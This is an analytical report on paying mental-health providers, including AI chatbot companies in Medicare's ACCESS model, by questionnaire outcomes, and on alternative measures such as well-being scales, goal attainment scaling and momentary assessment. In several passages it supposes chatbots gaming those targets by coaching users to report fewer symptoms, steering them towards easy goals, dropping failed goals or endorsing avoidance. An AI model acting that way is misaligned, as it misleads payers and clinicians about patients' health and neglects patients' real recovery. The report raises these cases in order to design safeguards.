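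Under a separate rule, CMS reduces a provider's payment if more than 10% of its patients receive certain new services elsewhere, including a psychiatric diagnostic evaluation. CMS wants to avoid paying twice for the same care. It applies only the larger of the two reductions. Providers must still refer patients whose needs they can't meet, but a company that sends many patients to a psychiatrist could lose up to a quarter of its payment.

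### How reporting change affects payment

A pass mark can turn a modest shift in scores into a large difference in payment. Suppose all of a provider's 1,000 patients start with a PHQ-9 score well above 10 and meet the GAD-7 target, so each patient passes if their PHQ-9 score falls by at least 5 points. If the changes follow a bell curve with an average fall of 2 points and a standard deviation of 4, a 5-point fall is 0.75 standard deviations better than average, and about 23% of patients pass.

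Now suppose the provider's app explains, before the final questionnaire, that a symptom counts only if it was bothersome. If this lowers every score by a further 2.6 points (the average difference in Young and colleagues' trial), the average fall becomes 4.6 points and about 46% of patients pass.

| Source of the fall in scores | Average fall | Patients who pass | Medicare payment |
|---|---|---|---|
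| 2 points of real improvement | 2.0 points | 23% | $72,000 |
| 2 points of real improvement and 2.6 of reporting change | 4.6 points | 46% | About $132,000 |
| 4.6 points of real improvement | 4.6 points | 46% | About $132,000 |

The explanation doubles the success rate and earns the provider about $60,000 without making anyone healthier. Medicare would pay the same amount to a provider whose patients had actually improved by 4.6 points. The provider may not have caused even the first 2 points of the drop, because regression to the mean alone could lower scores that much.

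CMS forbids providers to change the questionnaires' wording, answer options, order or layout, and says it will ask for screenshots of what patients see. That would stop a company from adding the explanation to the form, but a chatbot could still give the same explanation in conversation a week earlier. Whether a chatbot's remarks would move scores by as much as 2.6 points is unknown, but a smaller effect would also be profitable. A shift of 1 point would raise the pass rate in the example from 23% to 31%.

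### Which AI companies are taking part

CMS (2026) published a list of accepted applicants on April 23. Those accepted for the behavioural-health track include Limbic Care, April Health by Wysa, Jimini Health, Headspace and Slingshot AI, which makes the chatbot Ash. Applicants still had to enrol in Medicare and sign an agreement before they could participate. Headspace did so, according to O'Reilly's American Medical Association article *CMS ACCESS Model launches in July*, which put the total at nearly 200 organisations across all four tracks. Mondaq's *CMS Expands ACCESS Model To Cover More Chronic Conditions* (2026) put the total at 160 in September.

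A company can take part in ACCESS without its chatbot providing the treatment. *AI Enters the Mental-Health Chat With Little Scientific Evidence Behind It*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, says ACCESS could pay companies that have mental-health chatbots, including Headspace. Headspace says its chatbot, Ebb, mainly listens to users, coaches them and directs them to helpful content. Each organisation in ACCESS must also have a physician responsible for patients' care. A company like Slingshot AI could not submit scores its model predicts from conversations, because CMS requires answers from the patients themselves.

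No results exist yet. The earliest possible date for a final score that counts is January 6, 2027, for patients who enrolled on the first day, and most scores will come later. *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions* (Landi, 2026) reported in September that CMS is expanding the programme anyway. Four new tracks will open in spring 2027, including one for substance use disorders. Health plans covering 165 million people have pledged to adopt similar payments. If the targets turn out to reward the wrong things, many other contracts may already have copied them.

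The scores could also influence regulators. Under the TEMPO pilot, the US Food and Drug Administration can let companies in ACCESS use certain digital health devices before it authorises them, while the companies collect performance data. Those data may later support an application for authorisation. A company in the pilot could therefore gain much more from a fall in PHQ-9 scores than the $72 that Medicare withholds.

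Some providers think the payments are too small to change much. In Becker's Behavioral Health's *‘The economics just don’t work’*, Anh Kremer of Sagent Behavioral Health, a Minnesota provider, says she welcomed the model until she saw the rates. Fierce Healthcare's *A deeper dive into the ACCESS Model* notes that many large digital-health companies are absent from the model. A payment of $180 a year covers very little of a therapist's time, and the provider can't bill Medicare separately for other services to the same patient. The rate therefore favours companies whose care is mostly automated, and those companies can also test most cheaply which messages lower scores.

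### Earlier experience with targets

Other health systems have attached money or targets to mental-health questionnaires. From 2006, the UK's contract with general practitioners paid practices for using a severity questionnaire, such as the PHQ-9, when they diagnosed depression. From 2009, it also paid them for using a second questionnaire some weeks later. These payments ended in 2013. The scheme is only a partial precedent for ACCESS because practices earned the same whatever the score, so they had no financial reason to want a lower one.

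The payment scheme did give doctors a possible reason to avoid diagnosing depression, since a note of "low mood" did not require a questionnaire. *Recent trends in the incidence of recorded depression in primary care* (Rait et al., 2009) reports that between 1996 and 2006, new diagnoses of depression fell from 22.5 to 14.0 per 1,000 people a year, while new records of depressive symptoms rose from 5.1 to 15.5. Nearly all of that change came before the payments began. Doctors may have recorded even more symptoms in place of diagnoses afterwards to avoid the questionnaire, but these figures can't show that they did.

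Dowrick and colleagues (2009) interviewed 34 general practitioners and 24 patients for *Patients' and doctors' views on depression severity questionnaires incentivised in UK quality and outcomes framework*. Patients generally liked the questionnaires and took them as a sign that the doctor was being thorough. Despite the payments, many of the doctors doubted that the scores were useful and trusted their own judgement more.

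England's NHS Talking Therapies, which provides psychological treatment for depression and anxiety, is closer to ACCESS because its main target was based on the scores themselves. The target was for half of patients who started above the cut-off on either questionnaire to finish below it on both. The service collects scores at nearly every session, so it has far fewer missing results than most. However, its recovery rate covers only people who attend at least two treatment sessions, whereas in ACCESS those who leave after one would count as failures.

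The national recovery rate stayed within a few points of 50% for years. Some critics find this suspicious, but a realistic target would produce the same pattern, so it is not evidence of manipulation. Scott (2018), in *Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT) – The Need for Radical Reform*, used diagnostic interviews to assess 90 people who had been through the service, and judged that only about one in ten had recovered. But Scott had met them as an expert witness in compensation cases, and people who are suing over an injury may be slower to recover than other patients, or less willing to say that they have. The gap between Scott's figure and the national rate is a good reason to interview a random sample of patients, but it does not show that therapists or patients distorted the scores.

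There is better evidence of a problem with screening in the US. *Reduced Accuracy of Intake Screening Questionnaires Tied to Quality Metrics* (Simon et al., 2023) studied 24 health centres and reported reduced accuracy in questionnaires tied to quality metrics. A common US metric gives a clinic credit for screening a patient for depression, but requires a follow-up plan if the result is positive. A negative result therefore satisfies the metric with less work. Staff could produce more negative results without being dishonest, for example by rushing through the questions or reading them out in a discouraging way. Unlike providers in ACCESS, these clinics earned no money for lowering scores. If answers can become less accurate when clinics are rewarded only for screening, rewarding them for lower scores is a greater risk.

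### Scores as feedback

Clinicians can use the same questionnaires without tying payment to the scores. In measurement-based care, the patient fills in a questionnaire regularly and the clinician uses the score to decide whether to change the treatment. A high score helps the clinician identify someone who needs more help, whereas in ACCESS it costs the provider money.

The most impressive trial is *Measurement-Based Care Versus Standard Care for Major Depression* (Guo et al., 2015), which randomly assigned 120 outpatients in China to ordinary drug treatment or to treatment that followed a schedule based on regular scores. After 24 weeks, 73.8% of the measurement group were in remission, compared with 28.8% of the ordinary-treatment group. The raters who judged remission did not know which group a patient was in, so the result does not depend on patients learning to report fewer symptoms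 on a form. But doctors in the measurement group also changed treatments more often and used higher doses, so the trial tested a set of rules for adjusting medication as much as it tested measurement.

Simply giving clinicians the scores does much less. *Routine use of patient reported outcome measures (PROMs) for improving treatment of common mental health disorders in adults* (Kendrick et al., 2016), a Cochrane review of 17 studies with 8,787 participants, found no clear benefit for symptoms. *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out, treatment duration, and deterioration* (de Jong et al., 2021) combined 58 studies of feedback during psychological therapy and found an average benefit of about 0.15 standard deviations, which would be around 1 point on the PHQ-9. The UK primary care trial of PHQ-9 monitoring mentioned earlier found no significant effect on depression.

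Feedback seems to help most when it identifies patients who are doing badly and prompts the therapist to respond. Delgadillo and colleagues tested this with 2,233 patients in NHS Talking Therapies (*Feedback-informed treatment versus usual psychological treatment for depression and anxiety*, 2018). A computer system compared each patient's scores with the usual course of recovery and alerted the therapist when the scores were worse than expected. Among patients with worse-than-expected scores, those whose therapists received alerts finished with slightly less severe symptoms than those whose therapists did not.

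Feedback of this kind depends on honest answers, which payment could undermine. A patient who has learned to give lower scores will not trigger an alert when they get worse. ACCESS requires scores at the start, every three months and at the end. The quarterly scores don't affect payment, so clinicians could use them as feedback, but the same company gives the same patient the same form each time, so any habit of answering more favourably would carry over to them.

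### The case for paying by outcome

Paying for each visit also has serious faults, and they would be worse for a chatbot. A therapist can see only so many people in a week, which limits what an insurer can spend, but software has almost no such limit. CMS argues that paying technology companies for each activity risks significant cost inflation because it rewards volume. A chatbot company paid per conversation would profit if users continued to need the chatbot.

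A payment per patient removes that incentive, but would reward a company for enrolling people and then ignoring them. Tying half the payment to results gives the company a reason to help and leaves it free to decide how, whether through a chatbot, a phone call from a nurse or a change of medication. A visit or chat message has no value if the patient stays depressed, and a PHQ-9 score is at least some evidence of whether the patient is still depressed.

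CMS has also tried to keep providers from turning away the patients who are hardest to treat, a familiar problem with outcome payment. Each target depends on the patient's own starting score, so a provider isn't penalised for accepting someone with severe depression. For the PHQ-9, the rule may overcorrect, making patients just above the cut-off the hardest to count as successes. A fixed 5-point fall is easier from 22 than from 11 because regression to the mean is larger and there is more room to fall.

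These arguments support paying partly for outcomes, but they don't depend on the provider collecting the scores that determine its own payment, or on a pass mark at which a single point can be worth $288.

### Audits, control groups and independent collection

CMS can audit any score, demand records of how the provider collected it, and take back payments the provider can't justify. Audits should deter a company from inventing answers or filling in forms for patients. They are much less useful against changes in how patients report their symptoms. If a patient marked "several days" after a month of hearing that everyone is tired, the records would show the patient's own answer on an unaltered form.

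CMS has stricter measurement rules for blood pressure than for the PHQ-9. Providers must use a validated cuff that transmits its readings, cannot type in values by hand, and must average at least three readings. People whose blood pressure was high only because they were in a clinic leave the programme if later readings show that they do not have high blood pressure and they have no other qualifying condition. CMS has no equivalent rule for people whose PHQ-9 score was high only because of a bad fortnight. Requiring two scores of 10 or more, two weeks apart, and using their average as the starting point would cost little and would reduce the amount Medicare pays for regression to the mean.

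In the first year of ACCESS, CMS randomly assigns about one in ten eligible applicants to a control group, which goes without the programme for 12 months but keeps its usual Medicare benefits. CMS will use insurance claims, surveys and other data to compare the two groups' costs, health and use of care. This could show whether ACCESS as a whole helps people, provided that CMS asks both groups the same survey questions in the same way.

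However, the control group does not affect what any provider earns. Payment depends only on change within each patient, so Medicare pays for natural recovery as if the provider had caused it. CMS could not easily base each provider's payment on the comparison with controls. If 500 people apply to one provider and 50 of them become controls, the comparison could reliably detect a difference in average PHQ-9 change only if it were about 2.5 points or more, assuming a standard deviation of 6. Most of the differences in the chatbot trials are smaller than that. CMS could instead estimate how much the controls improve across the whole programme and set the pass mark above that, so that ordinary recovery alone would not earn a provider the full payment.

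Medicare could pay an outside organisation to contact a random sample of each provider's patients on a fixed date and ask the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 questions. This would stop the provider from choosing a good week or submitting the best of several scores. With 100 completed interviews, the estimated success rate would be accurate to within about 10 percentage points. That is enough to expose a provider that reports 60% when the real figure is 35%, though not to distinguish 46% from 50%. The outside organisation would also need to collect the starting scores, because a provider can gain by making patients look worse at the beginning.

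If a chatbot has taught a patient to discount symptoms, the patient's scores could still be misleading when an outside interviewer asks the questions. Medicare needs other information to detect this, and it already requires some, including answers to a global-change question. If many of a provider's patients meet the 5-point target but answer that they are no better, CMS should investigate before releasing the withheld money. Patients might give an encouraging answer to that question too, and the provider currently collects it. An independent interviewer could ask it in the same call, and also ask whether the patient can do more of their daily tasks.

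## Measuring functioning, well-being and personal goals

One way to find out whether treatment has changed more than patients' symptoms is to ask whether they can do more of their daily tasks. Researchers have developed standard questionnaires on functioning, well-being and quality of life, as well as personal measures on which patients rate problems or goals they chose themselves. Any of these could replace or supplement the PHQ-9 as a target for a chatbot, but they are worth the extra effort only if they add information or if their scores are harder to improve without helping the patient.

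### Standard questionnaires

| Measure | What people rate | Period | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHODAS 2.0 (12-item version) | Difficulty with activities such as housework, concentrating, walking and keeping up a friendship | 30 days | 0 to 48, higher is worse |
| WHO-5 | How often they felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in daily life | 2 weeks | 0 to 25, higher is better |
| Warwick-Edinburgh Mental Wellbeing Scale | How often 14 positive statements applied, such as feeling useful or close to others | 2 weeks | 14 to 70, higher is better |
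| ReQoL-10 (Recovering Quality of Life) | How often 10 statements applied, on matters such as hope, loneliness, trust and enjoyment | 1 week | 0 to 40, higher is better |
| Overall change | Whether they are better or worse than at an earlier date | Since that date | One answer |

The first four measures add up the answers, as the PHQ-9 does, so people with very different lives can have the same total. WHODAS 2.0 covers any health condition, and several of its items concern standing, walking, washing and dressing. A 22-year-old with depression may have no trouble with these, which leaves fewer items that could show recovery. A 75-year-old with arthritis may score badly on them even if treatment for depression works well.

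WHO-5 and the Warwick-Edinburgh scale contain only positive statements, so they can show improvement in someone who has no symptoms. This makes them suitable for products aimed at the general public. In *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, Tong, Wong and colleagues (2025) point out that most chatbot studies have been limited to clinical populations and symptom reduction. Their own trial of 285 participants included mental well-being as an outcome.

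These questionnaires also overlap with the PHQ-9. WHO-5 has an item on waking up rested, WHODAS has one on concentration, and ReQoL-10 has one on thinking that life is not worth living. Some of their agreement with the PHQ-9 therefore comes from these similar items.

A question about overall change lets patients decide what matters. *Validity and reliability of the English and translated Chinese versions*, a study of a palliative care questionnaire, used one with five options from "much better" to "much worse". The study identified patients who reported no change, then checked whether their questionnaire scores had also stayed the same. As an outcome measure, a question about overall change has the weaknesses of any single question and of any rating that relies on memory.

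### Whether they change along with symptoms

Few chatbot trials have used these measures. Only one of the nine student studies that Nyakhar and Wang reviewed used the short Warwick-Edinburgh scale. That study tested the Mind Tutor app for six weeks and found almost no change in well-being, although the reviewers rated the study's quality as poor.

Kuta and colleagues' study is a better test because it measured symptoms, impairment and well-being in the same people. Each of the 147 participants used a therapy chatbot, used ChatGPT or only completed questionnaires. None was in psychiatric treatment. The impairment scale measured how severe depression was and how much it interfered with people's lives. The table gives each chatbot's advantage over questionnaires alone after three weeks, in standard deviations, with 95% intervals. Positive numbers favour the chatbot.

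| Measure | Therapy chatbot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | 0.47 (0.11 to 0.84) | 0.44 (0.06 to 0.82) |
| Depression severity and impairment | 0.25 (−0.15 to 0.66) | 0.12 (−0.26 to 0.50) |
| WHO-5 | 0.12 (−0.26 to 0.51) | 0.20 (−0.17 to 0.56) |

The therapy chatbot's advantage was 2.7 points on the PHQ-9 and 0.6 points out of 25 on the WHO-5. Kuta and colleagues suggest that chatbots may affect symptoms more than daily life. They may be right, but the trial can't establish this, because an effect of 0.3 standard deviations on all three measures would fit every interval in the table. Only 92 participants completed the final questionnaires, and three weeks may be too short for people's lives to change much. A company that advertised only the PHQ-9 result would still be leaving out the results on the other two measures, which buyers should know.

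Longer treatment also produces different results on different measures. In *Are We Comparing Apples with Oranges?*, Krause, Edbrooke-Childs and colleagues (2021) studied 572 English adolescents with anxiety or depression who rated their symptoms, functioning and personal goals at least twice during specialist care. The study did not use the PHQ-9 or GAD-7 to measure symptoms.

| Improved on | Share of adolescents |
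|---|---|
| Personal goals | 69.9% |
| Symptoms | 43.0% |
| Functioning | 28.8% |
| All three | 15.6% |
| None of them | 19.9% |

Of the people whose symptoms improved, 55.7% did not improve in functioning, and a third of those whose functioning improved did not improve in symptoms. Krause and colleagues cite studies of adults in which functioning recovered later than depressive symptoms, which would explain part of the mismatch.

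The thresholds also explain some of the gap between the 28.8% who improved in functioning and the 69.9% who improved on their goals. For 83% of these adolescents, the functioning result came from a single five-item scale that runs from 0 to 10. The scale was so unreliable that a score had to fall by about 4 points to count as improvement. The average starting score was 4.3, so a typical adolescent would have had to report almost no remaining difficulty. For goals, a rise of 3 points out of 10 on any one goal was enough, as long as no other goal fell by as much. The two percentages are therefore not a fair comparison of how much functioning and goals improved.

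Using a different functioning scale would not have solved the problem. For 43% of the 161 adolescents who completed two such scales, one scale showed improvement and the other did not, so agreement was hardly better than chance. A service that chose its definition of success afterwards could report a success rate of 16% for the same 572 patients by requiring improvement on every measure, or 80% by requiring it on at least one.

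Well-being scores can improve more than symptom scores. Simpson, Ashworth and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of NHS Practitioner Health*, followed 388 doctors and dentists through six months of care. Scores improved by 1.24 standard deviations on the Warwick-Edinburgh well-being scale and 0.86 on the PHQ-9. The study had no control group, but it is a reason not to conclude from one small chatbot trial that well-being scales respond poorly.

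### Measures that patients help to write

PSYCHLOPS (Psychological Outcome Profiles) fits on one page. Patients write down the problem that troubles them most, another problem, and something these problems make hard to do. They rate each from 0 to 5 for how much it affects them, and answer one fixed question about how they have felt in the past week. The total runs from 0 to 20. *Evaluating the Impact of Eating Disorder Early Intervention* explains that later forms repeat the original problems and let patients add a new one.

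Patients often name problems that the PHQ-9 does not cover. *Capturing and missing the patient's story through outcome measures* (Sales, Neves et al., 2017) studied 107 Portuguese patients in psychiatric and addiction services. Among those who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, 95% named at least one problem that was clearly absent from it. One patient wrote, "I have no courage to break up with my husband."

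The coders knew what the researchers hoped to find, but they counted only clear mismatches, and a nine-item symptom list could hardly cover unhappy marriages and expiring job contracts. It is less clear how much the omission matters for measuring change. Sales and colleagues acknowledge that the missing problems may improve and worsen along with the symptoms, in which case the PHQ-9 would still track them indirectly.

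*A Neuroaffirmative, Self-Determination Theory–Based Psychosocial Intervention for Adults With Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder* describes a version of the Personal Questionnaire in which participants name up to 10 issues and rate their distress about each from 1 to 7 at the start of every session. With the Goal-Based Outcome tool, which Krause and colleagues used, patients set up to three goals and rate their progress towards each from 0 to 10.

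Reliability is harder to establish for these measures than for the PHQ-9 because each person's items are different. Cronbach's alpha for PSYCHLOPS was 0.64 in *Effectiveness of a brief behavioural intervention on psychological distress among women*, a trial in Kenya, and 0.75 to 0.82 in other studies. Those figures show only that a person's own problems tend to have similar ratings. For the Goal-Based Outcome tool, *Young people's experiences of setting and monitoring goals in school‐based counselling* cites acceptable retest reliability and a reliable-change threshold of 3 points.

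Personalized measures vary widely in how closely they agree with standard questionnaires. *Schema therapy versus treatment as usual for outpatients with difficult-to-treat depression* reports a correlation of 0.74 between PSYCHLOPS scores and a general measure of distress after treatment. In research cited by *Goal formulation and tracking in child mental health settings*, goal scores correlated at only 0.10 to 0.39 with standard measures. A low correlation could mean that goal ratings capture something the standard measures miss or that the ratings are noisy, and we can't tell which from the correlation alone.

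Personal measures usually show more change than standard ones. In Simpson and colleagues' study, PSYCHLOPS scores improved by 1.86 standard deviations, more than twice the improvement on the PHQ-9. The usual explanation, which is plausible, is that every item matters to the patient, so irrelevant items don't dilute the result. But patients choose the items by naming what troubles them most at that moment, so regression to the mean probably also accounts for some of the change.

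The calculation adds to this effect because Simpson and colleagues divided the average change by the standard deviation of the starting scores. If nearly everyone names a serious problem, starting scores will be close together. A 5-point fall is 1.0 standard deviation when starting scores have a standard deviation of 5, and 1.7 when it is 3. So a larger effect on PSYCHLOPS does not by itself show that it is a better measure.

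The researchers also conclude that PSYCHLOPS and the Warwick-Edinburgh scale together captured 96% of patients with marked improvement, and that a service might drop the GAD-7, but their method doesn't support this. The 96% is the share of patients for whom the two measures differed by less than a certain limit, and the researchers calculated that limit from the spread of those same differences. About 95% of patients will usually fall within limits set this way, even if the measures barely agree.

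The forms are short, but many patients never reach the last one. *Measuring Psychological Change during Cognitive Behaviour Therapy in Primary Care* reports that only 47% and 34% of patients in two earlier studies of PSYCHLOPS had complete results. The original form compared only the first and last sessions, so patients who left early had no change score. A version for use during therapy now reduces that problem.

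### How Goal Attainment Scaling works

Goal Attainment Scaling is designed to put different people's goals on a common scale. Before treatment, the patient and clinician agree on several goals and describe five possible results for each, scored from −2 (much worse than expected) through 0 (the expected result) to +2 (much better than expected). For someone who rarely leaves home, 0 might be going out three times a week, and +1 going out every day. Three goals require 15 descriptions, so the method takes far more work than PSYCHLOPS.

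A formula then combines the results into one number, called a T-score:

T = 50 + 10Σwx / √((1 − ρ)Σw² + ρ(Σw)²)

Here *x* is the result for each goal, *w* is the goal's weight, and ρ is the assumed correlation between results on different goals, usually 0.3. Suppose a patient has three equally weighted goals with results of +1, 0 and +1. Then Σwx is 2, Σw² is 3 and (Σw)² is 9:

T = 50 + 20 / √(0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 9) = 50 + 20 / 2.19 ≈ 59

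The square root is the standard deviation that Σwx would have if each result had a standard deviation of 1 and every pair of results correlated at ρ. Dividing by it should give T-scores an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. But as *Goal Attainment Scaling in Patients With Burning Mouth Syndrome* notes, this assumes that people set goals without bias. If a clinic's goals are too easy, its average can be above 50 even if the treatment is poor.

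The number of goals also affects the score. A patient who does slightly better than expected (+1) on every goal has a T-score of 60 with one goal, 64 with three and 65 with five. *Exploring the responsiveness of goal attainment scaling* (McGarrigle, Roberts and colleagues, 2019) reports that guidelines recommend at least three goals and that most of the evidence for the method comes from studies that followed this advice.

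Studies also differ in how they score a patient's starting condition. It is −1 in *Individualized Remotely Supervised Motor Activity Programs Promote Rehabilitation Goal Achievement* and −2 in *Effectiveness of Family–Professional Collaboration on Functional Goals Achievement*. If a patient reaches the expected level on three equally weighted goals, the T-score rises by 14 points under the first convention and 27 under the second. *Psychotherapy integration under scrutiny* describes a third version, a scale from −2 to +4 with the starting condition at 0. T-scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same rules.

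The formula treats the step from −1 to 0 as equal to the step from +1 to +2, which may be wrong. *Feasibility, reliability and validity of a modified approach to goal attainment scaling* lists this among the main criticisms, along with subjective scoring and goals that are irrelevant, too easy or too hard. Independent judges can agree fairly well on the results. The method's originators reported agreement of 0.87 and 0.71, according to *Nonverbal synchrony of head- and body-movement in psychotherapy*. In studies of autistic children cited in *An Intervention for Sensory Difficulties in Children with Autism*, reliability was lower for judging how difficult a goal was (0.77) than for judging whether it was measurable (0.98).

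### Using these measures as targets

Suppose a developer rewarded a chatbot for high T-scores and let it help users write their goals. If a user wanted to return to work, the chatbot might suggest starting with something manageable, such as updating a CV. That can be good advice for people who feel overwhelmed, but the reward would favour it even for people who are ready for more. A user who beat expectations by two levels on three easy goals would get a T-score of 77, while one who went back to work exactly as planned would get 50.

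Changing the weights or dropping goals can also raise the score. A patient with one easy goal at +2 and two important ones at −1 scores 50 when the weights are equal. Tripling the weight of the easy goal raises the score to 60. For a patient with results of +1, 0 and −2, deleting the failed goal raises the score from 45 to 56. Someone other than the chatbot or its developer should therefore approve the goals and weights at the start, and abandoned goals should stay in the calculation.

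Payers would face the same problem with human providers. Insel reports that the National Committee for Quality Assurance, which sets quality standards for US health care, has been promoting goal attainment as an outcome. He supports payment by results but acknowledges that providers can game the metrics. A provider paid a bonus for every patient with a T-score of at least 50 would have a reason to set lower expectations before treatment began.

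Scores on well-being scales depend on how people interpret words such as "cheerful" and "useful", though not on a goal's difficulty. A chatbot could ask users to list three good things about their fortnight just before they complete the WHO-5. The exercise might improve their mood or only remind them of happier days. Young and colleagues' trial of the word "bothered" did not include a well-being scale, so the size of any such effect is unknown, but there is no good reason to assume that positive questions are unaffected.

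Someone who finds job interviews and parties difficult could report less difficulty on a functioning scale such as WHODAS after giving up on both. A chatbot rewarded for lower WHODAS scores might learn to endorse that decision, much as one rewarded for lower anxiety might encourage avoidance. WHODAS also includes a question about how many of the past 30 days people were unable to carry out their usual activities. Those answers are easier to check because an employer or university may have attendance records.

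The question about overall change is probably the easiest to influence, since people answer it by judging the period in which they used the product. Users who have grown fond of a chatbot may say out of gratitude that they are much better. Someone independent should ask the question, as with Medicare's version.

Randomised trials can use personal goals more safely than payers can. If all participants set their goals before random assignment, the two groups' goals should be equally difficult on average, even though individual goals differ. Both groups need to set goals because goal-setting has an effect of its own. *Leveraging Single-Case Experimental Designs to Promote Personalized Psychological Treatment* cites estimates of this effect ranging from 0.34 to 0.40 standard deviations. If only the chatbot group set goals, a benefit of goal-setting could be mistaken for a benefit of the chatbot.

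### Whose goals they are

A patient's goals in therapy can depend partly on who their therapist is. Iovoli, Rieger and colleagues (2026), in *From Goals to Gains*, analysed the goals of 645 patients who had cognitive behavioural therapy at a German clinic. Patients and therapists chose the goals together during the first six to eight sessions. Differences between therapists accounted for about 40% of the variation in whether patients chose a symptom-related goal, about 15% for personal growth goals and almost none for relationship goals.

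The 40% is uncertain because it rests on the 25 of 645 patients who chose no symptom goals. Some influence from therapists is also desirable, since patients may not know what therapy can achieve. But each of these therapists saw about six of the patients, while a chatbot may have a million users. If it tended to steer conversations towards sleep or productivity, those goals would become more common among its users, and the company could mistake the result for what people want.

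In the same study, patients who made more progress on their symptom goals finished with fewer symptoms (a correlation of −0.45) and fewer problems on a broader questionnaire about functioning (−0.53). The correlations for relationship and well-being goals were weaker, at −0.33 to −0.39. These correlations are large enough to suggest that goal ratings are informative, but patients supplied both sets of answers, so a tendency to answer positively would contribute to the correlations too.

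Goals also change during therapy. A woman who begins treatment hoping to return to her old job may realise after two months that the job was making her ill. Leaving it could be good for her, yet her original goal would score −2. Replacing the goal would let the decision count as progress, but a system that can replace goals freely can also remove its failures from the record. The sensible compromise is to keep rating the original goal, record the new one with the date and her reason for the change, and report both. PSYCHLOPS already allows something similar, since its later forms keep the first problems and leave space for a new one.

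Patients who reach a goal can also leave treatment early. Krause and colleagues cite a trial in which some depressed adolescents left within three sessions because they felt they had achieved what they came for, although standard measures did not show it. A company would need symptom scores as well as goal ratings to find patients who leave while still depressed.

Some goals are harmful. A person with anorexia may want to reach a dangerously low weight, and an anxious person may want to arrange their life so that they never have to take a bus. Both goals are specific and easy to rate, and rewarding a chatbot for goal attainment would encourage it to help with either. Therapists ask what the person hopes the goal will bring and negotiate a different one. A chatbot can have the same conversation, but it should not be rewarded for a goal that only it has approved. Clinicians would need to set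 rules for which goals are off limits and review those that the rules don't clearly cover.

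## Tracking one person with repeated short reports

Ratings of symptoms and goals usually cover a week or more, so one number summarizes many different days. In momentary assessment, people report how they feel at that moment, once or several times a day, for weeks or months. This relies less on memory than a two-week questionnaire does, and each person's reports can be compared with their earlier ones. It could also give a chatbot feedback within hours on whether someone feels better.

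### Prompts, items and personal baselines

In *A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms*, Elmer, Wolf and colleagues (2025) sent 25 people seeking psychotherapy six prompts a day for three weeks. One prompt arrived at a random moment in each two-hour window between 8 am and 8 pm, so the reports covered the whole day and participants couldn't prepare for them. Participants rated their negative emotions, stress, loneliness and repetitive negative thoughts from 1 to 7. People can instead start a report themselves when something happens, such as smoking a cigarette, which *Investigating Best Practices for Ecological Momentary Assessment* calls event-based sampling. That would suit panic attacks, but people would have to decide what counts as one.

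The items need to measure something that can change within hours, such as "I feel stressed at the moment", rather than appetite over the past fortnight.

A stress rating of 4 may be ordinary for one person and alarming for another. If someone's ratings average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a 4 is far outside their usual range. Comparing people with their own baseline accounts for this, but if someone is depressed throughout the baseline period, their depressed ratings will count as normal. A personal baseline therefore can't replace an assessment of how ill the person was at the start.

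Daily reports also preserve patterns that an average removes. These two invented people rated their mood from 1 (worst) to 10 (best) for 14 days.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person E | 4, 4, 3, 4, 5, 4, 4 | 4, 3, 4, 5, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| Person F | 7, 7, 1, 1, 7, 6, 1 | 2, 7, 7, 1, 1, 7, 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

Person E's mood was low and hardly changed. Person F had seven fairly good days and seven terrible ones, and a clinician would want to know what happened on the terrible days.

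### How much two weeks of reports can show

Fourteen daily reports contain less information than 14 independent ones, because today's mood tends to resemble yesterday's. If the correlation between one day and the next is φ, and it fades steadily over longer gaps, *n* reports tell us about as much about the average as this number of independent reports:

n(1 − φ) / (1 + φ)

With a correlation of 0.4, 14 reports are equivalent to 14 × 0.6 / 1.4, or 6, independent reports. If a person's daily ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the typical error in their fortnightly average is 1.5 / √6, or about 0.6 points. A change between two fortnights must then exceed about 1.7 points to count as reliable.

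Asking more often adds little information when consecutive reports are strongly correlated. Six prompts a day would produce 84 reports in a fortnight, but if consecutive reports correlated at 0.8, they would be worth only about nine independent ones. Tracking the person for longer is more useful than asking more often. At one report a day and a correlation of 0.4, it takes about 33 days to collect the equivalent of 14 independent reports.

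### Why group results may not describe one person

A correlation across people need not hold within one person. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, illustrate this with typing. Across people, faster typists make fewer mistakes because they are more experienced, but any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster.

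They compared the two kinds of correlation in six sets of repeated measurements. In one, 78 people, 43 of whom had depression or generalised anxiety disorder, rated their symptoms four times a day for 30 days. Across people, depressed mood and worry had an average correlation of 0.71. Within each person over time, the average was 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.22, so for some people the two hardly moved together. For fear and avoidance, the average was 0.46 across people and 0.23 within each person, and *Person, Population, Mechanism* points out that a few people had a negative correlation. A chatbot that told every user that worry was lowering their mood would be wrong about some of them.

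Fisher and colleagues emphasise that correlations varied two to four times as much between individuals as between groups. This overstates the contrast, because their "groups" were the same people at different moments and were bound to give similar results. The differences between individuals are still too large to be explained by chance, which would produce a standard deviation of roughly 0.1 in the correlations with about 130 reports per person.

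They also claim that group findings apply to individuals only if a process is ergodic, meaning it works the same way in everyone and is stable over time. Adolf and Fried reply in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability* that this condition is stricter than necessary. Researchers can often account for the relevant differences between people, and random assignment accounts for them when estimating average treatment effects. This is a good defence of clinical trials. If a chatbot lowers depression scores by 2 points on average, that is a reason to offer it to the next patient, though no one can tell from the average whether that patient will benefit.

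### Warnings of relapse

A simple way to follow one person's trend comes from factory quality control. Schreuder, Schat and Ceulemans (2026), in *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context*, describe a version that first uses a baseline period to establish a person's average level of negative mood and how much it varies. Each new rating then updates a running average:

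z = (new rating − baseline average) / baseline standard deviation

new running average = 0.9 × old running average + 0.1 × z

An alarm goes off when the running average exceeds 0.55. If someone reports daily and their negative mood rises by one standard deviation and stays there, the running average goes from 0 to 0.10, 0.19 and 0.27, and passes 0.55 on the eighth day, ignoring random variation. A single day at three standard deviations above normal adds only 0.3, which then fades.

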